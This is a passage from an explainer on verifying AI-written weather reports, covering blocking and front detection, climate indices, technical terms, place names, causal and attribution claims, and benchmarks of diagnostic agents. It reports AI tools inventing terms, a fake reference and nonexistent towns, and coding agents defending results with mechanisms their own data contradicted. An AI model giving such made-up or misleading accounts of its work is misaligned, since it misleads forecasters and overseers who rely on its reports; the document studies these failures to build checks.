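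The rule uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about five and a half kilometres up. This height normally decreases towards the pole, and the wind blows from the west. On the southern side of a block, the height increases towards the pole instead, and the wind turns easterly. Schalge, Blender and Fraedrich (2011), in *Blocking Detection Based on Synoptic Filters*, give the rule as two height gradients, one on each side of the high. With heights $Z$ at 40°, 60° and 80° N, they are

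$$\text{GHGS} = \frac{Z_{60} - Z_{40}}{20} \qquad \text{GHGN} = \frac{Z_{80} - Z_{60}}{20}$$

A longitude counts as blocked if GHGS is above 0 and GHGN is below −10 metres per degree of latitude.

Suppose the heights at 20° E are 5,450 m at 40° N, 5,500 m at 60° N and 5,100 m at 80° N. GHGS is (5,500 − 5,450)/20 = +2.5, and GHGN is (5,100 − 5,500)/20 = −20. Both conditions hold, so 20° E is blocked. If the height at 60° N were 5,440 m, GHGS would be −0.5 and 20° E would not count as blocked, although a forecaster might hardly notice the difference on a map.

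This result covers one longitude at one moment. To test for "a blocking high over Scandinavia this week", the checker must also choose a range of longitudes, a minimum width and a minimum duration. Schalge and colleagues found that requiring a block to last ten days cut the overall blocking frequency by more than 85%. Published estimates of how often a longitude is blocked run from 5% to over 20%, mainly because researchers use different criteria.

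The basic rule also accepts cut-off lows, which are isolated pools of cold air with low pressure, because they can reverse the southern gradient too. A program could therefore wrongly confirm a model's blocking high by finding a low. Schalge and colleagues remove many of these cases by also requiring the height near 60° N to be above the median for that latitude.

Other researchers have changed the threshold. *A New Mathematical Framework for Atmospheric Blocking Events* (2019) uses −12 instead of −10 to select stronger blocks, so a northern gradient of −11 no longer qualifies. Filippucci, Maddison and Bordoni (2026), in *Tracking Summer Greenland Blocking*, relax the threshold to 0 because a strong jet on the poleward side is less common at high latitudes. They also take the heights 15° apart and keep only blocks that last five days and cover at least 500,000 km² on average.

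A real block can fail the gradient rule. *Identifying the onset and decay of quasi-stationary families of almost-invariant sets* (2024) compares three detection methods on two blocks from the summer of 2003. All three detected the block over eastern Europe and western Russia, but only the method based on heights at least 100 m above normal detected the one over western Europe from 2 to 12 August, during that summer's deadly heatwave. A checker using only the gradient rule would have wrongly concluded that this second block did not exist.

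The checker should therefore run several accepted rules and call a block invented only if none of them detects it. The checker can also compare the block with expert labels, but these exist for few places and seasons. In *Spatiotemporal Detection and Uncertainty Visualization of Atmospheric Blocking Events*, Li, Nowack and Wang (2026) score their detection method against blocks that experts had marked in 41 European summers of ERA5 data.

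### Fronts that forecasters draw differently

Fronts are more difficult because forecasters still mostly draw them by hand, and they disagree. Software can look for sharp changes in temperature or humidity, but the user has to choose the variable, height, amount of smoothing and threshold, as *Definition, detection, and tracking of persistent structures in atmospheric flows* (2021) notes.

Dravilas, Stoicescu and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement in *SATFRONT*, named after their machine-learning system for detecting fronts. They compared the 2024 charts of four European weather services with those of the UK Met Office, using the critical success index:

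$$\text{CSI} = \frac{H}{T + F}$$

$T$ is the number of front pixels on the Met Office's chart, and $H$ is the number of those within 150 km of a front of the same type on the other chart. $F$ is the number of front pixels on the other chart that have no such match on the Met Office's. Perfect agreement gives 1.

| Source of the fronts | CSI against the UK Met Office |
|---|---|
| Irish service | 0.501 |
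| Dutch service | 0.468 |
| German service | 0.376 |
| Finnish service | 0.277 |
| SATFRONT, satellite images and ERA5 | 0.591 |
| SATFRONT, satellite images only | 0.428 |
| ASII, an operational detector with hand-written rules | 0.133 |

Some of the disagreement is about the type of front. If one service draws a warm front where another draws an occluded front (a cold front that has caught up with a warm one), the pixels don't match, even though both charts show a front there. The services also follow different conventions and concentrate on their own regions, so a low score doesn't mean that either chart is poor. SATFRONT scored well partly because it was trained on the Met Office's charts, whereas ASII wasn't trained on any service's charts.

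Even so, relying on one detector is risky. ASII found only 36% of the Met Office's front pixels, so a checker who treated every front missing from ASII's output as invented would reject nearly two-thirds of what UK forecasters drew. Using ASII to confirm fronts would be no safer, since 76% of the front pixels it drew had no match on the Met Office chart.

A sensible test for the front across Ohio would accept any type of front within about 150 km on any official chart. If no chart has one, the checker can look for a change in temperature, humidity and wind across the line. Temperature alone probably isn't enough. A companion paper, *Detecting Weather Fronts from Satellite Observations* (2026), replaced one group of ERA5 variables at a time with values from a random date. SATFRONT's score fell by 0.31 when humidity was replaced and by 0.21 when wind was, but by only 0.04 when temperature was.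 The satellite images already contain a lot of information about temperature, which may explain part of the difference. If the charts show no front nearby and all three variables are nearly uniform across Ohio, the model almost certainly made the front up.

### Three checks for an index

A front is a pattern in the air, but an index exists only because somebody defined it. The checker can therefore work in this order:

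1. Look for the name in an official list or the research literature.
2. Compare the report's use of the index with its published definition, including the region, baseline, averaging period and units.
3. Recompute the value from the original data.

A report might claim that the Niño 3.4 index is +1.2 °C. The name is easy to find. The index is the average sea surface temperature of the Pacific between 5° N and 5° S and between 170° W and 120° W, minus the region's 30-year average for the same time of year. If the region averaged 27.9 °C in November and the November average for 1991–2020 is 26.7 °C, the index is 27.9 − 26.7 = +1.2 °C, and the claim is correct. With an older, cooler baseline of 26.5 °C, the same sea surface temperature would give +1.4 °C.

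Related indices are easy to confuse. The World Meteorological Organization's guide (WMO, 2026) describes the Oceanic Niño Index as the three-month running average of Niño 3.4. If Niño 3.4 was +0.6 °C in September, +0.9 °C in October and +1.2 °C in November, the Oceanic Niño Index centred on October is +0.9 °C. A report that calls November's +1.2 °C the "Oceanic Niño Index" has mislabelled a monthly Niño 3.4 value. The threshold for El Niño also varies. NOAA uses 0.5 °C, while the guide gives 0.8 °C for Australia, which calculates Niño 3.4 from a different dataset. A report could therefore correctly say that +0.7 °C is above NOAA's threshold but below Australia's.

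A report can also quote a correct number but misinterpret it. The Watchers (2026), a news site about natural hazards, gave the weekly Niño 3.4 value in February 2026 as "−0.9°C (30.4°F)". That conversion would be right for a water temperature, but the index is a temperature difference, and a difference of −0.9 °C is −1.6 °F. The article also converted a neighbouring index of 0 °C to 32 °F, which would put the sea off Peru at the freezing point of fresh water. A person or a simple conversion program may have made the mistake, but a checker who compared only the Celsius figures would miss the same mistake in an AI-written report.

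Recomputing the value can go wrong without warning. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to average Kp, an index of disturbances in Earth's magnetic field, from three files of hourly data. The files had no header row, so a standard file-reading function treated the first row of data as column names. Merging the files produced a table 260 times too long without raising an error. An automatic rule caught the problem, and the agent's next attempt passed. Without the rule, the wrong average could have made a true claim look false.

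### When a new index looks invented

The name check causes false alarms when an index is rare or new. On 13 January 2026, Timofeyeva (2026) announced in *Public Information Statement 26-05* that NOAA would use a Relative Oceanic Niño Index for official monitoring from 1 February. A checker with a list from 2025, or a model judge trained before the change, might mark this name as invented.

According to the Climate Prediction Center's *CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026), the older Oceanic Niño Index does not account well for the warming of tropical seas. RONI compares the El Niño region, Niño 3.4, with the tropics as a whole. If Niño 3.4 is 1.2 °C above its average and the whole tropics are 0.5 °C above theirs, the difference is +0.7 °C, before averaging and a scaling step. A checker who didn't recognise the new name and recomputed the old index would get a different number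 and mark a correct value as wrong.

Searching more widely helps. PreventionWeb reports that the weather services of Australia and New Zealand had adopted the relative index before NOAA did, so a search beyond US sources would have found it. But even a search of the whole web has a cut-off date. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests whether models flag unfamiliar terms, creates fake terms by combining pieces of real ones and discarding any that appear in a web-scale collection of text. A real index proposed after the collection's cut-off date would also be missing from it, so this check would wrongly classify the index as fake.

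If a checker can't find an index on any list, it should count as unverifiable until the checker has asked for a definition. If the report gives one, the checker can recompute the index. If nobody can supply a region, a baseline or a source, the index is probably invented.

### Terms that experts would not use

A technical term may have no region or baseline to recompute, so the evidence for it is how specialists use it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test, although it wasn't designed specifically to find invented terms. It tests AI tools against a published review of the Spanish plume, a pattern in which warm, dry air spreads north from Spain above a moist layer and can lead to severe storms in western Europe. The review covers 102 articles published between 1968 and 2023, of which 18 discuss the plume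 in substance and the rest mention it only in passing.

The team ran the tests in July and August 2026 and withheld the review from the tools. Five tools first searched for the articles. Each found between 7 and 42, and together they found 57 different articles. Limited access was a large part of the problem. With a university library login, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) found 79 instead of 15.

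Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) then received all 102 articles and recorded what each contained. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was genuine, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. NotebookLM also recorded a "prefrontal trough", a line of low pressure ahead of a front, in 33 articles where the benchmark has none. Claude Code made this error in 10 articles and Codex in none, but Codex missed six of the seven troughs that the benchmark does record.

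Next, each tool wrote a synthesis of the articles on ten set themes, with a source and page for every claim. Two storm experts, Schultz and Anderson-Frey, rated the syntheses without knowing which tool wrote which. Schultz led the published review, and Anderson-Frey had no part in it. For each theme, they scored writing, depth, accuracy, insight and usefulness from 1 to 5, for a total of 300 ratings.

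| Tool | Accuracy (Schultz) | Insight (Schultz) | Accuracy (Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Anderson-Frey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The two experts gave the same mark only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, so their ratings can't show which tool is best. Both found the syntheses more accurate than insightful. In the last task, proposing future research, Codex and Claude Code made suggestions close to those in the published review, while NotebookLM mostly repeated gaps already named in the articles.

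In their written comments, the experts also point out errors in terminology. Some involve "underrunning", the process in which warm, moist air flows out from under a capping inversion (a warm layer that acts as a lid) and can then rise into storms.

| In a synthesis | What is wrong | Would searching for the term catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Edge-of-lid escape" | A coined phrase for underrunning | Yes, at the time |
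| "Undercutting" | The wrong word for underrunning | No, meteorologists use the word for other processes |
| "CIN" for capping inversion | CIN stands for convective inhibition | No, the abbreviation is real |
| The plume as a warm, moist layer | The original definition has warm, dry air above a moist layer | No, several of the 102 articles make the same mistake |
| A warm conveyor belt bringing cooler air | It brings warmer air | No, the term is real |

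Four of the five errors use real words, so only someone who knows what the words mean would object. Searching the literature for a term also becomes less reliable with time. "Edge-of-lid escape" now appears in Al Kalbani and colleagues' own article, so a program that only looks for the phrase could accept it.

References can also be invented. The scored searches and syntheses contained no invented articles. But the team excluded a NotebookLM search because it had used the benchmark's public data, and that search listed a nonexistent article with the DOI of an unrelated paper. A program that only checked whether the DOI was real would have accepted the reference.

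The team ran each tool once, on one topic, and didn't count the invented terms, so the study can't show how common they are. The team also gave the tools all the source articles and strict instructions not to make unsupported claims. A model writing a weather report without either would probably invent more terms.

### Towns that were not on any map

Place names are much easier to check. In January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. According to Mellen's Washington Post story *‘Whata Bod’*, the map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod" to its south. Neither place exists. The agency confirmed that the office had made the base map with AI, and the office deleted the post two days later.

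This was an AI-made image, so it doesn't show how often language models invent towns in written forecast discussions. But a program could have caught the problem in seconds by reading the labels off the image and comparing them with the US government's list of place names. Checking the wind forecast would have missed it, because the forecast could have been right for that spot under any name. The program should also suggest near matches, since some of the map's other labels were misspelled.

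### Which approach catches which invention

Comparing a report with an expert's text, testing it against data and writing only from computed results catch different inventions.

| Invention | Comparison with an expert's text | Test against data | Writing only from computed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front or block | Only if the expert's text rules it out | Yes, if the accepted rules all find nothing | Yes, if a detector runs first and the model can name only what it finds |
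| Index | Rarely | Yes, after the name and definition checks | Yes, if the model can use only indices that experts have coded |
| Technical term | Rarely, but an expert reading the report can catch it | No | No, unless a program also checks the wording |
| Place | Rarely | Yes, with a list of place names | Yes, if software adds the names from such a list |

The comparison column is weak because, as with SPACE, a feature missing from an expert's text could be invented, or it could be real and the expert left it out.

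Writing from computed results works best for features that software already detects well. Yu and colleagues gave their agent TempestExtremes, a program that detects and tracks cyclones. They didn't limit its reports to the cyclones the program found, but a stricter system could. Computing an index protects against made-up values only if the inputs are real. One of the agents that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe invented climatologies, which an index needs as a baseline.

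Terms are the hardest case because the model generates the wording after the calculations are finished. A program could compare every technical phrase with a glossary and send any that are missing to a meteorologist, who would then judge a few phrases instead of a whole report. This check would have caught "edge-of-lid escape", but "CIN" is in every glossary, so a meteorologist would still have to read the sentence around it to check how it is used.

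## Whether observations can test causal claims

A report can describe only real features, use every technical term correctly, and still give the wrong cause for the weather. If it attributes a hot week in Kansas to a ridge, a reader can use weather archives to confirm that the ridge was there and that Kansas was hot. But the explanation also implies that Kansas would have been cooler without the ridge, and no archive has a record of that week without it.

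Language models often give causes that their data don't support. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, tested this on sensor and survey records of college students' sleep, activity and mood. Three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) wrote 14,922 explanations of why a particular day was unusual for a student. They often described the day correctly but attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. These unsupported causes were a bigger problem than mistakes about the order of events. Giving the models more data didn't reliably help, and telling them to stay within the data helped only partly. Larger models may make this error less often, but a forecast discussion has to give reasons, so a model could invent one in nearly every paragraph.

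### Four kinds of causal claim

Observations are much better at ruling out a cause than at confirming one. A cause has to exist, start before its effect and act in the right direction, and data can often show that a supposed cause fails one of these conditions.

| Kind of claim | Example | Observations refute it if | What they can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local physical mechanism | Sinking air cleared the sky over Nebraska | The air was rising, or the sky cleared before the air began to sink | That the sky would otherwise have stayed cloudy |
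| Link between distant regions | El Niño brought southern California a wet winter | There was no El Niño, or the winter was dry | That the winter would otherwise have been drier |
| Cause of a single event | A ridge and dry soil caused a heatwave in Kansas | There was no ridge, or the soil dried only after the heat began | How hot Kansas would have been without them |
| Influence of climate change | Climate change made that heatwave four times as likely | Temperatures were ordinary, so there was no heatwave | How likely the heatwave would have been without warming |

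Claims about local mechanisms are the easiest to support, because we can use well-tested physics to work out what would have happened without the supposed cause. Sinking air warms by about 9.8 °C per kilometre as the pressure around it rises, and warmer air can hold more water vapour, so cloud tends to evaporate. A checker who finds strongly sinking air over Nebraska therefore has good reason to expect less cloud than there would have been without it.

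No simple law connects the Pacific to rain in California, so claims about El Niño's effects on distant regions rely on model experiments and statistics from many years. Suppose 20 of 30 El Niño winters were wet in southern California, while only 40% of other winters were. At that 40% rate, 12 of the 30 would have been wet. The extra eight suggest that El Niño raises the odds of a wet winter, unless something else affects both. But rain gauge records can't identify those eight winters. The evidence could therefore support a report's claim that El Niño made last winter's rain more likely, but not that El Niño caused it.

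### A heatwave, a ridge and dry soil

Suppose an AI-written report attributes a heatwave in Kansas from 18 to 22 July, when afternoon highs averaged 41 °C instead of the usual 34 °C, to a strong ridge and dry soil. As with any claim, the checker first defines the region, dates and thresholds, and can then look in the data for the signs each cause should have left.

| What to check | What would count against the claim |
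|---|---|
| Afternoon highs at weather stations | Highs close to the July average |
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure surface | No ridge over Kansas, or one that arrived after the heat |
| Vertical motion and cloud | Rising air, or thick cloud that blocked the sun |
| Soil moisture before 18 July | Normal or wet soil that dried only during the heatwave |
| Evaporation | As much evaporation as in a normal July |
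| Afternoon highs and night-time lows | Nights further above normal than afternoons, since dry soil acts mainly by day |
| Wind direction and temperatures upwind | Enough hot air blowing in to explain the heat without the soil |

Dry soil matters because of how the ground uses the energy it receives:

$$R_n = H + LE + G$$

$R_n$ is the net energy that reaches the ground as radiation, $H$ heats the air, $LE$ evaporates water, and $G$ warms the soil. Suppose $R_n$ is 500 W/m² and $G$ is 50 W/m². Moist soil might use 300 W/m² for evaporation, which leaves 150 W/m² to heat the air. If dry soil uses only 100 W/m² for evaporation, 350 W/m² heats the air. Over six hours (21,600 seconds), the extra 200 W/m² would warm a layer of air two kilometres deep by about 2 °C:

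$$\Delta T \approx \frac{200 \times 21{,}600}{1.1 \times 1{,}005 \times 2{,}000} \approx 2$$

The denominator is the product of the air's density, its heat capacity and the depth of the layer. Dry soil could therefore explain part of the 7 °C, but not all of it in a single afternoon. The effect can build up over several days.

Two of the checks are weaker than they look because the heat itself affects the data. Warm air expands, so each degree of warming in the air below the 500 hPa surface raises that surface by about 20 m. If that air is 5 °C warmer than usual, expansion alone will raise the surface by about 100 m, and the checker may mistake an effect of the heat for its cause. Looking at the days before the heatwave helps to tell them apart. ERA5's soil moisture has a similar problem, because the system adjusts it partly to fit temperature and humidity readings near the ground. A hot,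 dry week can make ERA5's soil look drier, so measurements from soil probes would be better evidence.

If the claim passes every check, the ridge and the dry soil were both there in time and could both have warmed Kansas, but the checks don't show how much each contributed. The checker could compare high temperatures under similar ridges over dry and moist soil in other years. But a ridge that had already sat over Kansas for weeks may have dried the soil, and it could also have warmed the region in other ways.

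A weather model can separate the causes by simulating the same week with each one removed. It might give these average highs:

| | Moist soil | Dry soil |
|---|---|---|
| **No ridge** | 34 °C | 35 °C |
| **Ridge** | 38 °C | 41 °C |

In these made-up results, the ridge adds 4 °C over moist soil but 6 °C over dry soil. Dry soil adds 1 °C without the ridge and 3 °C with it. A report could fairly call the ridge the larger cause, but the soil has no single share of the total 7 °C, because part of the warming occurs only when both causes are present. Another model might give different numbers. The experiment doesn't show why the ridge formed or whether climate change made the heat worse.

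### Event attribution and a world without warming

Event attribution is the study of how climate change affected a particular weather event. In July 2026, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published an assessment of the field. According to the accompanying release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), researchers compare an event's likelihood and intensity in the current climate with those in a "counterfactual" world without human-caused emissions.

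ERA5 can show how hot Kansas was in a given week, where that week ranks since 1940, and whether such weeks have become more common. But it reconstructs only the climate that occurred, and nobody has measured the climate without human influence. Trends in ERA5 combine human influence with natural variations, so researchers also need climate models and statistical models to separate the two.

PreventionWeb describes two ways of making the comparison. One measures how climate change altered the odds of that type of event, and the other measures how it altered the event itself, for example by making a heatwave hotter. For the odds, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Science Behind the Headlines* uses $p_1$ for the probability of an extreme temperature today and $p_0$ for its probability in the counterfactual climate. Two common summaries are

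$$\text{Probability ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad \text{Attributable fraction} = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose Kansas reaches 41 °C in 40 of 1,000 simulated summers with today's climate and in 10 of 1,000 without warming. Warming then makes such a heatwave four times as likely (0.04/0.01 = 4). The attributable fraction is 0.75, meaning that warming accounts for 75% of the heatwave's probability. A careless writer could turn that into "climate change caused 75% of the heat", which is a claim about temperature.

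The first study of this kind examined the 2003 European heatwave. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the researchers counted how often simulated summers passed a 1.6 °C threshold, with and without climate change. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a heatwave.

A checker who finds an attribution claim in a generated report should therefore look for a published study of the same event and compare the wording, especially the baseline and the verb. A study can compare today with pre-industrial times or with a more recent period. The verb matters because a disaster can be influenced by climate change without being caused by it. Dessler, a climate scientist, argues that "Did climate change cause this disaster?" is a bad question because heatwaves and hurricanes would still occur without human influence.

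Without such a study, the type of event gives some guidance. The committee has the most confidence in results for extreme heat and cold, and the least for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which most global climate models are too coarse to simulate. Confidence is also lower in places with short or patchy records. Eos' *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame* reports that confidence is low for specific hurricanes and wildfires. But in Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*, the committee's chair, James Hurrell, lists tropical storm intensity and dangerous wildfire weather among the high-confidence areas. The two accounts are probably compatible, since hot, dry, windy weather doesn't start a fire by itself. A checker should treat "warming made the fire weather worse" and "warming caused the fire" as different claims.

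Experts also disagree about methods. *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?* (García-Portela and Maraun, 2023) examines a criticism of the "storyline" approach, in which researchers take the weather pattern as given and study how warming changed the event. Researchers who prefer to calculate an event's odds object that storylines could overstate human influence, for example if warming made the heat under a high-pressure ridge worse but made such ridges rarer.

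Changes in weather patterns are especially hard to attribute. The climate scientist Michael Mann and colleagues found that, over half a century of rapid Arctic warming, the number of episodes in which large waves in the summer jet stream grow and get stuck rose from about one to three per summer. The committee wrote that such changes "have not yet been definitively linked to anthropogenic warming". Mann (2026), in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, calls this misleading and argues that attribution studies underestimate the effect of warming because their models simulate these waves poorly. Mann is defending his own research, but his point about models is important because the observed increase doesn't show how many episodes there would have been without warming, and a model that simulates the waves poorly can't estimate that number reliably.

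### Correct results with the wrong mechanism

In a simulation with known physics, researchers can check an AI agent's explanation as well as its result. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, did this in June 2026 with a particle physics task. A coding agent received a program that simulates muons and electrons passing a light detector buried in ice, and had to find out whether the arrival times of photons (particles of light) could distinguish the two.

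One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive soon after the first:

$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{photons arriving within } W \text{ of the first}}{\text{all photons in the event}}$$

When $W$ is about one nanosecond, the share is higher for muons than for electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and one short stretch of its track sends a sharp burst of light to the detector. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds.

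Eulig ran 28 episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task five times with each of four prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted it once per prompt. An episode counted as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the result held up on the agent's own data but the agent's explanation either contradicted those data or was broader than they supported. Agents that offered no mechanism for their final choice couldn't fail in this way.

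| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five required steps, including a challenge to the conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Working formula supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background supplied | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| **Total** | **4 of 20** | **3 of 8** |

The three Claude agents that failed the open question did so in similar ways. Each calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of an event's own duration. At 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents attributed the difference to a sharper initial burst from electrons. But in the same data, the share within one nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, so the muons had the sharper burst. The agents' measure was higher for electrons because electron events contained about eight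 times as many photons, and a few late ones lengthened the total duration so much that most of the others fell in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were similar, the difference disappeared.

An agent that corrects one mistaken explanation may still make up another. All five Claude agents given the partly false background noticed that their data contradicted it. But one then defended its choice of measure by claiming that muon light spreads over 10–15 nanoseconds, when its data showed 6.7.

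Eulig proposes testing a mechanism under changed conditions. The checker turns it into a prediction, such as "electrons should score higher than muons", and tests it at a distance that the agent didn't use as evidence. This test caught four of the seven failures, though a mechanism that passes could still be wrong. Catching the other three required calculating the one-nanosecond measure, so the checker already had to know a correct method. Eulig classified the episodes alone and designed both checks afterward, so catching all seven failures doesn't show how well the checks would work on new cases. The sample is also too small to estimate how often agents make this mistake, and newer models may make it less often.

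The same idea works for the Kansas heatwave. If dry soil raised the temperature, similar ridges over moist soil should bring lower maximum temperatures. The result would be less conclusive than the detector simulation's, because the simulation can hold everything but the distance fixed, while past weeks in Kansas differ in many ways besides their soil.

### What the scores of diagnostic agents measure

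*EWE* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that specialises in explaining extreme weather and tests it on 103 heatwaves, storms, droughts and other events from the past decade. The agent plans its analysis from guidelines that experts wrote, retrieves ERA5 data and 30-year averages, draws maps and interprets them. It also checks its code and figures for mistakes. GPT-4.1 then scores seven stages of the work with checklists that a language model wrote from a handmade example. People verified a sample of the checklists.

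These are the scores for three of the stages, out of 1, when GPT-4.1 graded each model separately:

| Model running the agent | Data exploration | Large-scale weather | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.800 | 0.758 | 0.981 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.370 | 0.779 | 0.839 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
| o4-mini | 0.751 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.729 | 0.530 | 0.587 |

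Newer models have replaced all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the lowest score for exploring the data but the second-highest for its report, so a good report score doesn't guarantee that the work behind it was good. GPT-4.1 also judged its own work. Jiang and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as another judge but dropped it because it marked down correct code.

The checklists cover causes. For example, an agent that finds the wind carrying spin into an area should explain that this makes air rise and helps a low develop. The judge also checks whether the text agrees with the figures. But the judge doesn't test whether the storm would have been weaker without that process, or whether another process explains the storm better.

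*HVR-Met*, whose initials stand for hypothesis, verification and replanning, sounds closer to a causal test. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a library of useful maps and indices from 584 papers on extreme weather, and five senior forecasters checked it. The system chooses five of these maps and indices as its hypothesis and examines whether each is anomalous. An index is anomalous if it is far from its 20-year average, and a map is anomalous if it shows a visible feature such as a front. The system replaces any that look normal and tries again, until it has five anomalies or reaches 50 turns.

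This procedure verifies that the anomalies exist, but not that they caused the event. It is also biased towards finding support. If an irrelevant factor had a 30% chance of looking anomalous during extreme weather, the system would collect five such factors after trying about 17. Tang and colleagues report that the better models needed only three rounds, which limits the problem, but a heatwave itself causes many anomalies.

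On 100 events, GPT-5's final reports averaged 3.94 out of 5, Gemini 3 Pro's 3.76, DeepSeek-R1's 2.97 and Qwen3-Coder's 2.33. Tang and colleagues report that 85% of the system's reports passed, with a pass mark of "greater than 4". If the judge gave whole-number scores, as its instructions suggest, every passing report would have scored 5, and the average would be at least 4.25. That is higher than any of the four averages, so a score of 4 probably also counted as a pass. For 30 events, experts' scores for the reports correlated with the judge's at 0.81.

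The scoring rules are more informative than the totals. The hypothesis score measures whether the chosen factors match the library and cover moisture, heat and air movement. GPT-5's hypothesis score fell from 4.70 to 1.27 when the team removed the library, which is unsurprising because the score depends on matching it. The report score penalises contradictions and features that the data can't verify, which is a useful check on the evidence. It also rewards rigorous causal reasoning, but the judge decides what counts as rigorous by reading the report. Tang and colleagues conclude that the system is as good as a junior forecaster, but they don't describe any test of junior forecasters.

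Other benchmarks compare the agent's explanation with an expert's. *SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about the mechanisms behind US extreme weather in 2021, and a model scores each answer from 0 to 10 against a forecaster's text. Yu and colleagues have a judge mark six criteria, including "meteorological reasoning", against the human discussion. A forecaster's explanation is useful, but the forecaster usually wrote it during the event and had no chance to test it either.

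### Causal chains that people find plausible

Asking people whether an explanation makes sense doesn't test it against data. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) took 276 pairs of causes and effects from online arguments about climate change. They asked nine language models to fill in the steps between each cause and its effect, which produced 16,230 chains.

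Ten master's and PhD students from a communication faculty then judged 36 chains by the model o1, with four students per chain. By majority vote, they found that every step caused the next in 27 chains (integrity) and that 24 chains were coherent. But the students agreed little more than they would have by chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.084 for integrity and 0.035 for coherence). Half of the 36 were chains that models had tended to reject, so the students must have confirmed the integrity of at least nine of those.

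All four students accepted a chain that runs from climate change to ocean acidification, the death of shell-forming organisms, disrupted food webs, collapsing fish populations and finally species at risk of extinction. Strictly speaking, the first step is wrong, because carbon dioxide causes both climate change and acidification, warming the climate and acidifying the oceans that absorb it. The students may have read "climate change" loosely, but nobody in the study compared any step with measurements.

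The models were no more reliable. When Allein and colleagues asked whether the effect caused the cause, the models still answered yes about half the time. Some of those answers may be right, since warming melts ice and melting ice also causes warming. But the models also changed many answers when the team put the same question in the passive voice, which suggests their answers depended partly on the wording.

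### Observable consequences and expert judgement

One argument for checking causal claims against data is that most explanations have observable consequences. If a report is right to blame dry soil, the soil must have been dry beforehand, evaporation must have been low, and afternoons should have warmed more than nights. Anyone can repeat these checks, and the quality of the writing doesn't affect the results. Eulig's test under changed conditions caught four wrong mechanisms using numbers the agents already had.

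The opposing view is that observations can't settle causal claims without expert judgement or physical models. Several explanations may pass every check, and someone has to decide which rival causes to consider. Working out what each cause would lead to also takes expertise, because a checker who doesn't know that dry soil acts mainly by day won't think to compare afternoons with nights. For climate change, simulations of a world without warming are an essential part of the evidence.

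Each argument is right about a different part of the claim. Checks against data should come first, because they can quickly rule out explanations that rely on a ridge that was absent or on soil that dried too late to be the cause, and because experts often disagree, as the three meteorologists who labelled claims for Yu and colleagues did. Expert judgement and model experiments can then be used to assess the remaining explanations.

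A writer can also leave out the untestable causal claim. "The heatwave developed under a strong ridge, over soil that had been dry since June" contains only claims that data can check, although many readers will still infer a cause. But forecast discussions exist to explain the weather, and a forecaster who never named causes would omit explanations that readers can't get from a table of temperatures.

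## How errors in the reference data affect the verdict

A checker who looks in ERA5 for a ridge over Kansas or snow in Columbia assumes that ERA5 is right. When ERA5 is wrong, the checker can mark a true claim as false or a false claim as true, and the calculation will look as sound as it would with correct data.

Researchers disagree about how much errors in the reference data matter. People who test AI weather models mostly treat reanalysis as the truth. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026), for example, starts every forecast from ERA5 and scores it against ERA5. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) also uses ERA5 as "ground truth", although it acknowledges that ERA5 contains errors that its scores ignore.

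Other researchers prefer direct observations. In *WeatherReal*, Jin, Weyn and colleagues (2024) argue that ERA5 often differs from measurements of the things people care about most, such as wind, rain, cloud and near-ground temperature, so they built a benchmark from weather station data. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) combine both in *Extreme Weather Bench*, using station readings, storm reports and cyclone tracks where possible and ERA5 elsewhere.

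### A false warm error over Ethiopia

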